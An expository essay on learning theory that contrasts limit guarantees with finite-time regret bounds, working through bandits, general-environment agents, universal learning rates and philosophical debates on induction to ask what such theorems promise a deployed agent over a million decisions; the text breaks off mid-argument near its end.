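# Asymptotic Learnability and Finite-Time Regret Bounds as Guarantees for Deployed Agents

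## What a learning guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that improve by acting and observing the results. A learning guarantee is a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions about the world, an agent using a particular learning method will perform close to the best possible, or within a stated distance of it. A limit guarantee shows that performance approaches the optimum as time goes to infinity, but gives no time by which it will be close. A finite-time bound gives a maximum for the agent's losses up to a stated time. The two can look similar when written down, but they support very different conclusions about a system that is about to be deployed.

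In a simple test case, an owner runs one agent once, and it makes one million decisions, roughly one every half-minute for a year. There are no other runs to average over and no decisions after the millionth. The owner wants to know what a given theorem establishes about that run.

### The agent and its world

At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history of past actions and observations. An environment is likewise a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

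The agent starts without knowing which environment it faces. A theorem about the agent therefore has to specify a set of possible environments, called the environment class, and it applies only if the real environment is in that class. Choosing a small class assumes a lot of prior knowledge about the environment. Guarantees for very large classes tend to be weak, and for some classes no useful guarantee exists.

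The most common class is Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments with states and actions where the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a robot's next position depends only on where it stands and which way it steps, its positions are the states of an MDP. A shop assistant is not in an MDP if a customer remembers last month's bad service, unless the state also records that service.

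Regret measures what the agent lost by having to learn. Over T steps:

Regret(T) = reward the best policy would have earned − reward the agent earned

Most theorems bound expected regret, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the agent. Regret is a demanding measure because it compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment, chosen with full knowledge of it. It is also narrow because it takes the reward as given. An agent with no regret has collected as much of the specified reward as possible, but if the designers left some harm out of the reward, regret does not count it.

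Many theorems also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%. The effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is the number of future steps that matter to the agent, which is 100 here. For all million decisions in the test case to matter, γ would have to be about 0.999999. Some limit theorems set T aside and let γ approach one, and these results take some care to interpret.

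### Two slot machines

The two-armed bandit is the simplest setting that illustrates both kinds of theorem. At each step, a player chooses between two slot machines, each of which pays out at a fixed rate unknown to the player. This is an MDP with a single state, since the player's choices don't change the machines. The best policy always plays the better machine, so expected regret is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the expected number of plays on the worse one.

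Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. A natural rule is to stay with a coin after a head and switch after a tail. Robbins worked out that this rule goes on losing for ever. In the worst case, where one coin never lands heads and the other does so 58.6% of the time, it costs 17.2 cents per toss in the long run. (Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can cost 50 cents.)

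He then gave a rule whose average loss does vanish. Before starting, the player draws up two lists of toss numbers, one for testing coin A and one for testing coin B. The lists never end, but they thin out, so that testing takes up a smaller and smaller share of all tosses. On every other toss the player uses the coin with the higher average so far, with ties going to B. Both averages converge to the true rates because both coins keep getting tests, and the tests themselves cost almost nothing in the long run. So for every pair of coins

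Regret(T) / T → 0 as T → ∞

This limit guarantee is sound, but it covers players who face very different risks over a million tosses. Robbins's proof works for any lists that thin out, so one player might test A at tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, and B one toss after each. Suppose A lands heads 60% of the time and B 50%. About once in a hundred runs (0.4 to the fifth power), A comes up tails on its first five tests. The player then stays with B for all but seven of the million tosses, because A's sixth test comes only at toss 100,000 and cannot lift its average above one in six. That leaves the player about $100,000 short. Another player, who tests A at the perfect squares and B one toss later, makes about 2,000 tests in the same million and is much safer.

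Fifty years later Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a theorem of the other kind for a rule they named UCB1. It works for any number of machines whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. At play t, each machine gets a score: its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / s), where s is the number of times the player has tried that machine. The player picks the highest score. A neglected machine has a large bonus, which forces a test sooner or later. For two machines whose rates differ by a gap Δ, the theorem comes to this, for every T:

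Expected regret(T) ≤ (8 ln T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

The proof bounds how often the player uses the worse machine. Once the player has tried it 8 ln T / Δ² times, its bonus is at most half the gap. After that, the player can choose it only if at least one machine's average differs from its true rate by more than that machine's bonus. The chance of this falls so fast with t that, summed over all later plays, it adds only a small constant to the expected number of plays on the worse machine. Each of those plays adds Δ to the expected regret, so multiplying their expected number by Δ gives the formula.

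The formula gives a useful bound for only some pairs of machines. Over a million plays, ln T is about 13.8. If the rates are 60% and 50%, expected regret is at most about 1,106, whereas always choosing the worse machine would lose 100,000. If the rates differ by only 0.01, the formula gives about 11,050, which is vacuous because even always choosing the worse machine would lose only 10,000.

The owner does not know the gap Δ, but can still find a bound that holds for every gap. Regret can never exceed T times Δ, so for each gap the owner can use either that limit or the formula, whichever is lower. The lower limit is highest where the two are equal, at a gap of about 0.0105, where both are roughly 10,500. So for any two machines in the class, expected regret over a million plays is at most about 10,500, or just over 1% of a unit per play.

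One type of theorem falls between these results and is easy to misread. As Auer and colleagues recount, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in this problem must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T, and found policies that achieve that rate. So no learner stops losing altogether, and only the average loss goes to zero. But their upper bound contains a term that shrinks to zero at an unstated speed. A theorem can therefore include a rate such as "log T" and still be a limit guarantee, because nobody can calculate from it how much the agent may lose by step one million.

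### Which comes first, the world or the time

The difference can turn on word order. Compare two statements about an agent and its environment class:

- For every world, there is a time after which average regret stays below 1%.
- There is a time after which, for every world, average regret stays below 1%.

A guarantee is pointwise if the convergence time can depend on the world, and uniform if one time works for every world in the class. For UCB1 on two machines, the uniform guarantee holds for expected regret, and the same arithmetic as above gives a time of a little over 1.1 million plays.

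Here is an invented class in which only the pointwise version holds. An agent tries to open a safe with a combination lock, testing one code per step, and earns full reward at every step once the safe is open. It can see how many digits the code has, and there is no upper limit on that number. By trying the codes in order, it opens a one-digit lock within 10 tries, a two-digit lock within 100, and an n-digit lock within 10^n. Average regret therefore goes to zero in each of these worlds, so the limit guarantee holds. But for any fixed number of steps, some lock has a code so long that the agent may still be trying codes after that many steps.

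In a million decisions, the agent is certain to open any lock of up to five digits with most of the run to spare. A six-digit lock may take the entire run, and the chance of opening a ten-digit lock is one in ten thousand. An owner who does not know how long the code is can conclude nothing about the run from the theorem. If the owner can establish that the code has at most four digits, 10,000 tries suffice for every remaining world. Similarly, in any finite class, the time needed in the slowest world is enough for all of them, though somebody still has to work out what that time is. Narrowing the class can therefore make a limit guarantee useful for a finite run, but somebody has to show that the real world belongs to the narrower class.

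Robbins considered both orderings in 1952. He defined the loss per toss for a given pair of coins, and the largest such loss over all pairs at a fixed number of tosses. He remarked that it would be interesting to know how small a rule could make that worst case, but he left the question open. He then turned to finding a rule whose average loss vanishes for each pair as the number of tosses grows, which he called a much simpler problem. It is simpler, which is partly why limit guarantees are so common.

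A finite-time bound may still depend on facts about the world that nobody knows. The UCB1 bound that contains the gap Δ, for example, differs from world to world, and an owner who cannot estimate Δ cannot compute it.

### Why anyone wants such theorems

Testing covers only the situations that testers think of or happen to meet. *Learning Theory*, a page of the alignment research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a model can do well on the loss it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting, such as when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. If its assumptions hold, a theorem covers every environment in the class, including those nobody has tested.

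This has made learning guarantees attractive to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." This is a finite-time guarantee that a deployer could use if someone can name the period in advance, but only a limit guarantee if the period is merely known to exist.

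The most sustained attempt to derive designs from such theorems is the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that experiments without an underlying theory give little confidence about new domains, scales and algorithms. If we could prove that a design is aligned within a mathematical model, we would only need to become confident in the model's assumptions. Kosoy also argues for a guarantee in every world of the class, rather than good average performance, because we observe only one universe, and an agent that does well on average over many possible universes may not do well in ours.

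How much the programme helps depends on whether its assumptions are easier to check than the agent's behaviour itself, and Kosoy acknowledges difficulties here. A realistic agent can only consider hypotheses simple enough for it to compute with, so the real world is probably not in its environment class. Learning theorists call this setting nonrealizable, and they understand it much less well for reinforcement learning than for simpler kinds of learning. Kosoy's later work includes regret bounds for models that assign each decision a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a model can leave part of the world unspecified.

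Even inside the class, convergence can be slow. Kosoy describes a password game in which the agent enters bits one at a time and a wrong password sends it back to the start. No mistake is permanent, and the game has a short description. Yet the game rules out a regret bound that grows only moderately with the length of that description, because the agent has to guess the password. For a 20-bit password, a million decisions allow 50,000 attempts at about a million possibilities, so the chance of success is less than one in twenty.

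Kosoy wants to know how fast agents learn as well as what they can learn, since an AI meant to learn human values must do so in a practical amount of time. The programme's theorems do not always establish how fast an agent will learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) derives a regret bound with an explicit rate for agents that cannot directly see their reward, but the bound holds only in the limit as γ approaches one, and the theorem does not specify its constant. Kosoy noted there that a term which drops out in the limit might be significant in practice. These limits are not a fault in the result, which was meant to establish that learning is possible at all in that setting, but they make it no help to someone with a fixed γ and a million decisions.

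### What a deployer has to ask

The owner in the test case first needs to know how badly the agent may behave before it converges, and whether a long-run guarantee constrains the first million steps at all, which philosophers of induction have debated for decades. If the limit is in the discount factor, the owner also needs to know what it means for an agent with a fixed horizon. If there is a finite-time bound, the owner should put in the real numbers of states, actions and steps to see whether the bound is vacuous, and then compare it with the regret measured in such agents. Expected regret is an average over many runs, and the owner gets only one. Some mistakes lead into traps, states from which the agent can never regain the reward that was available before, so the owner needs to know whether the theorem assumes there are none and, if it does, what other guarantee to look for. Many deployed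 systems are frozen models, whose weights no longer change, so a theorem about learners may not apply to them. The owner can judge what the theorem could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in its stated setting, only after answering these questions.

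## Finding what a limit theorem allows before convergence

A limit guarantee does not restrict what a learner does in any fixed number of initial steps. One can prove this by taking a learner that converges, replacing its first billion actions with bad ones, and checking that the guarantee still holds.

### A billion wasted plays

Take the two slot machines again, paying out 60% and 50% of the time, and a player who follows UCB1. Now change the instructions. The player first uses the 50% machine a billion times, whatever happens, then forgets everything and starts UCB1 from scratch. The wasted plays cost 0.1 each on average, so after T plays (for T above a billion)

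Expected regret(T) = 100,000,000 + UCB1's expected regret over T − 1,000,000,000 plays

Dividing both sides by T turns total regret into average regret per play. After a trillion plays, the wasted ones contribute 0.0001 to this average, and their contribution keeps shrinking as T grows. UCB1's contribution also goes to zero. With other pairs of machines, the wasted plays may add more regret, but never more than a billion in total, so the modified player's average regret goes to zero for every pair. This is the same limit guarantee that UCB1 has.

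In the test case, the modified player never reaches UCB1 and can expect to lose the full 100,000.

The argument also works in any finite-state MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a learner's average regret vanishes from every starting state.

1. Replace its first N actions with arbitrary ones. These can cost at most N.
2. After them the agent may stand in a worse state than the best policy would have reached. Let D be the average length of the longest trip the agent might need between two states, taking the quickest route. The agent could travel to the better state, so its bad position costs at most D.
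3. From there the original learner starts afresh and adds its own regret over the remaining T − N steps.

Regret(T) is therefore at most N + D plus the original learner's regret over T − N steps. N and D are fixed, so their contribution to average regret goes to zero as T grows. The second step relies on the absence of traps, because D isn't finite if the agent can't get back.

The obvious reply is that nobody would build such a learner. That is true, but the limit theorem holds for the sensible player and the absurd one alike, so an owner who prefers the sensible one must be relying on something else, such as UCB1's finite-time bound or experience with the algorithm. (Some philosophers of induction still defend long-run standards against this complaint.)

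### Optimal in the limit

Regret counts past losses, but much of the theory of general agents only looks forward. In the setting that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied, the environment class contains every deterministic world that a computer program could simulate. The value of a policy at time t is the discounted reward that it will collect from t onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's shortfall is the best value available from its present history minus its own value. They defined two standards:

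- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of the class, its shortfall goes to zero.
- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of the class, the average of its shortfalls over all steps so far goes to zero.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. Neither definition includes past losses, and an agent already in a trap counts as optimal because no action available there would do better.

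Lattimore and Hutter showed that even these lenient standards often cannot be met. Their argument against strong optimality uses an agent with two actions, up and down. In a simple environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent's value must approach 1/2 there, so from some time T onwards it can never choose down at every step of a block that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If it did, its value at the start of the block would be at most 3/8. With γ = 0.99, such a block lasts 29 steps.

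A second world matches the plain one until T. After T, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that once a full block of downs has been played, every further down gives 1. The agent never plays a full block, so it sees the same rewards and acts the same in both worlds. In the second world its value never exceeds 1/2, while switching to down permanently would be worth at least 3/4, so the shortfall stays at 1/4 or more forever. Strong optimality in the plain world forces this agent to give up long experiments, so it cannot discover that they now lead to higher rewards.

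The diagonal argument shows that no computable policy can be even weakly optimal. For any computable agent, one can construct a world that runs the agent's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This world is computable because the agent is. The agent never receives any reward, so in the test case it loses all million units. Lattimore and Hutter did not think this ruled out good agents in practice, because the hostile world has to be about as complex as the agent. They made an exception for worlds that contain other learning agents. An agent that deals with people who can study or copy it may be closer to the hostile case than one that controls a boiler.

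Their remaining negative result concerns how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). The total weight from step t onwards is then 1/t, and half of it always lies beyond step 2t. Let the action up give reward 1/2 and down give 1/4, and suppose a hidden reward of 1 becomes available only if the agent plays down from some step t right through to step 2t. To find it, the agent has to experiment for as many steps as it has already taken. If it does this again and again, its average value keeps dropping measurably below the optimum. If it ever stops for good, there is an environment where the hidden reward can be found only after that point. So with these weights no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

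With ordinary geometric discounting (weights γ^k), a weakly optimal policy does exist. The agent keeps a list of all the worlds in the class, picks the first one that fits its history, and acts optimally for it. At each step k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, lasting about ln k steps. If the agent has settled on a wrong world and this is losing it reward, a burst will eventually contain the actions that expose the error.

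The wait can be extremely long. In a million steps the agent starts about 14 bursts, none longer than 14 steps, and spends roughly 100 steps exploring at random. But the proof relies on bursts of about 368 steps to rule out a lasting average shortfall of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and bursts that long first become possible after more than 10^159 steps. Even then, the chance that a given burst contains the right actions is about one in 2^369. The agent may do much better than the proof guarantees, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. No one can run the agent either, because finding the first world that fits a history is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter remarked that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

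### Thompson sampling and Inq

Later work reached stronger guarantees over larger classes. The natural candidate for these guarantees was the Bayes-optimal agent, which assigns a probability to each possible world, updates on what it observes, and maximises expected reward. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Orseau proved this agent is not asymptotically optimal in some computable worlds because it stops exploring too early.

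Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, changed how the agent uses its beliefs. Their agent draws a world at random according to its current probabilities, follows the optimal policy for that world for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The class can be any countable set of worlds, including random or partially observable ones, as long as it contains the true world and the agent initially gives that world a probability above zero. The discount weights need only have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every world of the class.

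The paper describes this guarantee as a weaker variant of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which bounds how much experience an agent needs to be nearly optimal with high probability. The weaker variant comes "without a concrete convergence rate", and the paper says a rate is likely impossible for classes this large.

One of their examples shows how much the missing rate can matter. Suppose there are 1,000,001 machines. The first always pays 0.999, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The player doesn't know which machine pays 1. Thompson sampling tries the other machines until it finds that one, which takes about 500,000 tries on average. Over a million plays, it therefore loses about half a million compared with always playing the best machine, even if it abandons each machine that pays nothing after a single play. A player who never leaves the first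 machine loses only 1,000. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal and this player is not, because the shortfall of 0.001 per play never goes away, but an owner with a million decisions to make should still choose this player.

An agent can also fail the limit standard and still be satisfactory over the run. For example, a player might choose between two machines that pay 1 and 0, and use the bad one at plays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 such plays in the first million, so its regret over that run is 20. Yet it is not asymptotically optimal in expectation, because each of those plays produces a shortfall of at least 1 − γ, however late it comes.

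Leike and colleagues also proved that average regret goes to zero, assuming that the world is recoverable. In a recoverable world, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the optimal policy can expect nearly as much future reward as one that was optimal throughout, and the difference vanishes as t grows. This is a more general form of the no-trap condition in the billion-step argument. The effective horizon must also grow more slowly than time. Geometric discounting satisfies that condition, but its horizon never grows, so the loss from a mistake that takes a fixed number of steps to repair never becomes negligible. Recoverability is then a very strong assumption, which fails even in many worlds where the agent can always repair its mistakes. Discounting with a slowly lengthening horizon avoids this problem.

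Their proof has room for an arbitrary beginning built into it. For any margin ε, it bounds regret over m steps by

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + a term proportional to the effective horizon at step m

where t₀ is a time after which the agent stays, in a discounted sense, within ε of the best policy. Every step before t₀ counts as a full unit lost. The theorem establishes that t₀ exists in each world but gives no value for it. If t₀ is above a million, the bound in the test case is vacuous.

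Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of worlds in which a detour becomes worth taking only after some unknown time. The agent can never rule out every later time, so it keeps trying the detour forever and loses a little reward each time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, closed this gap with an agent called Inq. With probability 1, Inq's shortfall goes to zero in every computable world, including random ones, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The up/down argument applies to deterministic policies, so it does not contradict this result. An agent that randomises can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero, for instance by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

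Inq considers "expeditions", plans of m steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about which world it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it, up to a probability of 1/(m²(m+1)) per step. It decides again at every step whether to continue. For a five-step expedition the cap is 1 in 150, so the chance of completing a given one through five separate decisions is at most 1 in 76 billion, or about 1 in 76,000 over a million starting points. The agent may take the same actions for other reasons, and shorter expeditions are much more likely. Even so, the mechanism behind the strongest guarantee in this line of work may contribute very little in the first million steps. A regret bound for Inq was left to future work.

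### Goals that no finite sample can settle

These theorems cover such varied environments that the lack of a convergence rate is unsurprising, but some goals have no finite-sample guarantee even in small, simple MDPs. In *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang (2025) asked which goals are PAC-learnable, meaning some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on quantities known beforehand.

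Yang's running example is a robot on a grid that should reach a flag and never step on water. Designers usually translate such a goal into rewards, which are PAC-learnable when discounted. But the robot wades through the water if the penalty is too mild, and never leaves its starting tile if the penalty is too harsh. The penalties that work depend on the discount factor and on details of the grid that the designer does not know. A guarantee for the reward may therefore give little assurance that the robot will achieve the goal.

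Another option is to state the goal directly in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Yang proved that goals in this language are PAC-learnable only if they are finitary, meaning that a known, finite number of steps settles whether the agent has met them. For example, "reach the flag within 15 steps without touching water" is finitary, but "eventually reach the flag and never touch water" is not.

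Suppose the robot has to choose one of two tiles to wait on forever. One is safe, and on the other each step carries a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into the water. The safe tile is certain to satisfy "never touch water", and the other is certain to fail it because the robot will eventually slip. A million trial steps on the bad tile reveal a slip only 0.1% of the time. More trials don't solve the problem, because for any number of trials there is a slip chance too small for them to detect. A deadline removes this difficulty. Over a million steps, the bad tile keeps the robot dry 99.9% of the time, so choosing it is almost as good as choosing the safe one.

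Yang extends the positive result to any computable goal, which roughly means one where a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to calculate the agent's performance to any chosen accuracy. For other goals, he proposes "limit PAC-learnability", where a sequence of learnable goals approximates the real one increasingly closely. Each approximation then has a finite-sample guarantee, but the guarantee covers the real goal only in the limit. An owner who knows that the run ends after a million decisions can make the goal PAC-learnable by writing that deadline into it, although learning it may still require more than a million samples.

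### Fast in every world, at an unknown speed

A theorem can state a rate, as Lai and Robbins's logarithmic bound does, and still give the owner no information about step one million. The clearest cases come from classification, where a learner sees n randomly drawn labelled examples and then must label new ones. A world here is a probability distribution over labelled examples. In classical PAC theory, a single error bound must cover every world consistent with a given class of labelling rules.

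Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argued that this is too pessimistic, because it lets the worst world change with the sample size. A practitioner has one source of data and can usually collect more of it. They therefore studied guarantees of the form

Error after n examples ≤ C × R(c × n), for every n

where R is a rate and the constants C and c may be different in every world. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, the best achievable rate for a class of rules is always one of three: exponential (e^−n), linear (1/n), or arbitrarily slow.

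Some classes allow exponential learning in every world but have no uniform guarantee. In a version of one of their examples, a town has k houses, each labelled by a coin toss, and each training example is a random house with its label. No learner can do better than chance on houses it hasn't seen, so a learner that memorises labels errs with probability ½(1 − 1/k)^n after n examples. For any fixed k, this probability falls exponentially with n. After a million examples, it is practically zero in a town of 1,000 houses, about 18% in a town of a million, and 49.95% in a town of a billion.

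The argument of Bousquet and colleagues seems right for someone who can keep collecting data and measuring the error, because they will find out when it is low enough. But the owner in the test case has a fixed budget, and without a cap on k the exponential rate gives no error bound below the 50% of pure guessing.

A guarantee only that error goes to zero is weaker still. In this setting, some learner achieves this for every class of rules, including the class of all measurable functions, which excludes almost nothing. Bousquet and colleagues point out that in the arbitrarily slow case, the learner cannot predict how fast it will converge.

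They also identify classes for which some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples, though no limit on the number is set in advance. Suppose the hidden rule is "label every whole number from t upwards as positive". A learner can answer "negative" until it meets its first positive number, then narrow down t by halving the remaining range. It will make finitely many mistakes, but if that first positive number is around 2^1,000,000, an adversary who picks the examples can force about a million.

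More recent results refine these rates, but the rates still depend on the world. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that the common method of choosing any rule that best fits the training data has four possible rates: the three above and log(n)/n. It also gives sharp constants where possible, but these are asymptotic, so they need not hold at a particular n. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that some rule in the class is almost perfect and again finds four cases. In one of them, the excess error falls faster than 1/√n in every world, but no specific faster rate holds for all worlds, so even the rate is partly a statement about the limit.

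### Logical induction

The same pattern appears in work on mathematical reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them each day. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The paper's criterion is that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices.

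Many attractive properties follow from this criterion, but it forbids only unlimited profits. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, traders could win a large but finite sum, and the criterion would still hold. The paper's appendix calls this closure under finite perturbations.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit", and call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They explain that consistency in the limit is not enough, because a reasoner could have it and still be 100% sure that a program outputs 0 and 100% sure that it outputs 1 until it can run the program. They therefore also wanted beliefs to be approximately consistent at finite times. Their algorithm achieves this, though they warn that some of its error terms vanish slowly.

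### Rate, constant, dependence

An owner reading a theorem should look for a rate, then for the constant in front of it, and then for what the constant depends on. Typical wordings differ a lot in what they give for the test case:

| Wording | What it gives at step one million |
|---|---|
| "Average regret goes to zero", "regret is o(T)", "asymptotically optimal" | No number |
| "The agent makes finitely many mistakes" | No number |
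| "Regret is O(√T)" | No number until someone supplies the constant and the time from which the bound holds |
| "In every world there is a C such that regret is at most C√T for all T" | A number for each world whose C the owner knows |
| "Regret is at most 20√T for all T, in every world of the class" | 20,000 |

Abstracts often omit whether the constant is uniform or pointwise, but readers can check the formal definition of the rate. At a million steps, a bound of C√T limits the loss to 1,000 if C = 1 and to a million if C = 1,000. The second bound is vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

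The owner can use a constant that depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the horizon if they can count these. A constant that depends on the number of houses in the town or the prior probability of the true world is usable only if someone can show, before deployment, how large the constant could be in any world the owner cannot rule out.

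## Deciding whether the long run constrains the short run

The complaint that a limit guarantee permits any conduct before convergence predates the theorems about learning agents. Philosophers have argued over it since the 1940s in connection with induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to general claims. Some justify inductive methods by proving that they reach the truth in the long run. Critics reply that such a proof doesn't help anyone decide what to believe today. Defenders have partly answered them by showing that a long-run requirement does restrict present beliefs if it is combined with a second requirement that ties earlier beliefs to later ones. This works for opinions about the color of ravens or emeralds, but it does much less for the owner of an agent that will make a million decisions, because the owner cares about losses.

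### Peirce's tides and Reichenbach's frequencies

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day and accepts that it always will. Lin, in *Convergence to the Truth*, quotes Peirce's justification that the Greek's method, if he persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". If the tide ever fails, the Greek will notice and drop the theory, and if it never fails, he already has the truth. Peirce did not claim that the Greek is right, or even probably right. Lin reads "must" as a guarantee covering every world that the inquirer's background beliefs leave open. Those worlds correspond to the environment class in a theorem about agents.

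Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, applied a similar idea to frequencies. His "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far, so 6 heads in 10 tosses give an estimate of 60%. Reichenbach could not prove that these estimates would ever be good, because a sequence may have no long-run frequency. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) explains that he instead offered a "pragmatic vindication" of the rule. Anyone who wants to know the long-run frequency can use the straight rule, because its estimates will approach that frequency if it exists.

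Rudolf Carnap, who was working on a rival logic of induction, objected in 1945 that, in Lin's paraphrase, a norm for the long run may be correct but unhelpful, because the norms we care about govern the short run. For example, suppose a player treats a coin as though it had already landed heads 9 million times in 10 million tosses, and adds the real tosses to this imaginary record. The player's estimates converge to the true rate for every coin, just as the straight rule's do. But after a million tosses of a fair coin, the player still puts the chance of heads at about 86%.

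According to Schulte, Wesley Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's reasoning about means and ends could not produce short-run rules by itself, and that it needed "pure norms" of inductive rationality, such as the Bayesian norm that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. That norm does not settle the short run either, because the stubborn player above is a coherent Bayesian who started out almost certain that the coin lands heads about 90% of the time. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, similarly argues that Bayesians who allow every coherent starting belief must also allow some that lead people to expect the opposite of what they keep observing.

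### Lin's raven problem

Hilary Putnam, a student of Reichenbach's, began a different reply in the 1960s, which Kevin Kelly, Schulte and Lin later developed. Many methods can converge in the long run, so Putnam's successors require a method to meet the highest standard achievable in the problem at hand. They show that this requirement sometimes rules out foolish behaviour from the start.

Lin's example is an inquirer who wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines them one at a time. After each raven, the inquirer's method gives the answer "yes" or "no", or suspends judgement. The background assumption is that if not all ravens are black, the inquirer would meet a counterexample sooner or later in a search that went on indefinitely. Lin defines three standards, from highest to lowest, which apply the contrast between uniform and pointwise guarantees to answers instead of regret:

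- Uniform convergence: the method gives the true answer from the nth raven onwards, with the same n for every world.
- Pointwise convergence with stability: in every world the method eventually settles on the true answer, and if it ever gives the true answer, it never withdraws it.
- Pointwise convergence: in every world the method eventually settles on the true answer, but it may give that answer and withdraw it before then.

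No method converges uniformly here. Suppose someone claims that 1,000 ravens are enough. After 1,000 black ravens, the method has to answer "yes", because all ravens may be black. But the inquirer would see the same 1,000 ravens in a world where the next one is white, and there the method has to answer "no". The same argument applies to any other number.

Pointwise convergence is easy to achieve. On the question of whether all ravens are black, ordinary induction converges by answering "yes" until a nonblack raven appears and "no" from then on. But a counterinductive method that answers "no" throughout the first million black ravens and only then changes to "yes" also converges in every world. It is similar to the learner that wastes its first billion actions.

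Adding stability excludes this inquirer. Suppose a method answers "no" after some run of black ravens, even a run of one.

1. All ravens may be black, so the method has to change to "yes" at some point if black ravens keep coming. Otherwise it would never converge in that world.
2. But a white raven might turn up after the change. In that world "no" was true all along, and the method gave the true answer and then withdrew it.

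A method that converges in every world and never withdraws a true answer cannot answer "no" while every raven so far has been black, whether it has seen one raven or a million. Neither requirement alone rules out that answer. Lin compares the reasoning to that of someone who may drink or drive but not both, and who has to drive, so must not drink.

A stable method can still suspend judgement, however. An inquirer who does so for the first billion black ravens and then answers "yes" satisfies both requirements. Someone who needs an opinion within a million observations may therefore get none from a method that meets Lin's middle standard.

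### Speed, retractions and grue

Schulte closes this gap by adding a preference for speed. One method dominates another if it settles on the truth at least as early in every possible world and earlier in some. He calls a reliable method (one that converges in every world) "data-minimal" if no other reliable method dominates it. He proved that a reliable method is data-minimal exactly when, at every stage, there is some possible future in which its current answer is true and it keeps that answer for good. A method that suspends judgement at any stage has no answer to keep, so it is not data-minimal.

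His other aim is to retract answers as seldom as possible in the worst case. His first example is a physicist asking whether a certain particle exists, on the assumption that if it does, some experiment will eventually detect it. A physicist who starts by asserting that it exists must eventually retract this if experiments keep failing to detect it. A better detector may then find the particle, forcing a second retraction. A physicist who denies that the particle exists until someone detects it retracts at most once.

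Only one method for this problem meets both aims, which is to deny from the outset that the particle exists and change that answer only if it is detected. The need for speed rules out waiting to answer, and the limit on retractions rules out believing in the particle before it is detected. Schulte presents this as a justification for a version of Occam's razor, which says not to posit things that could in principle be observed but have not been.

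Speed is a weak requirement by itself. A physicist who asserts through a thousand failed experiments that the particle exists, and then denies it, is also data-minimal, because at each of those stages the next experiment might have found the particle. Reichenbach's rule shows the same weakness. Cory Juhl proved in 1994 that the straight rule is speed-optimal, meaning roughly that no other convergent rule is at least as fast on every sequence and faster on some. A simple argument shows why:

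1. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the straight rule gives 60%. Suppose a rival rule gives 70%.
2. If every later toss lands tails, the true long-run frequency is 0. The straight rule's estimate is already within 65 percentage points of the truth and only gets closer, while the rival's isn't that close yet.
3. If the rival's estimate is below 60%, a future of nothing but heads makes it the slower one in the same way.

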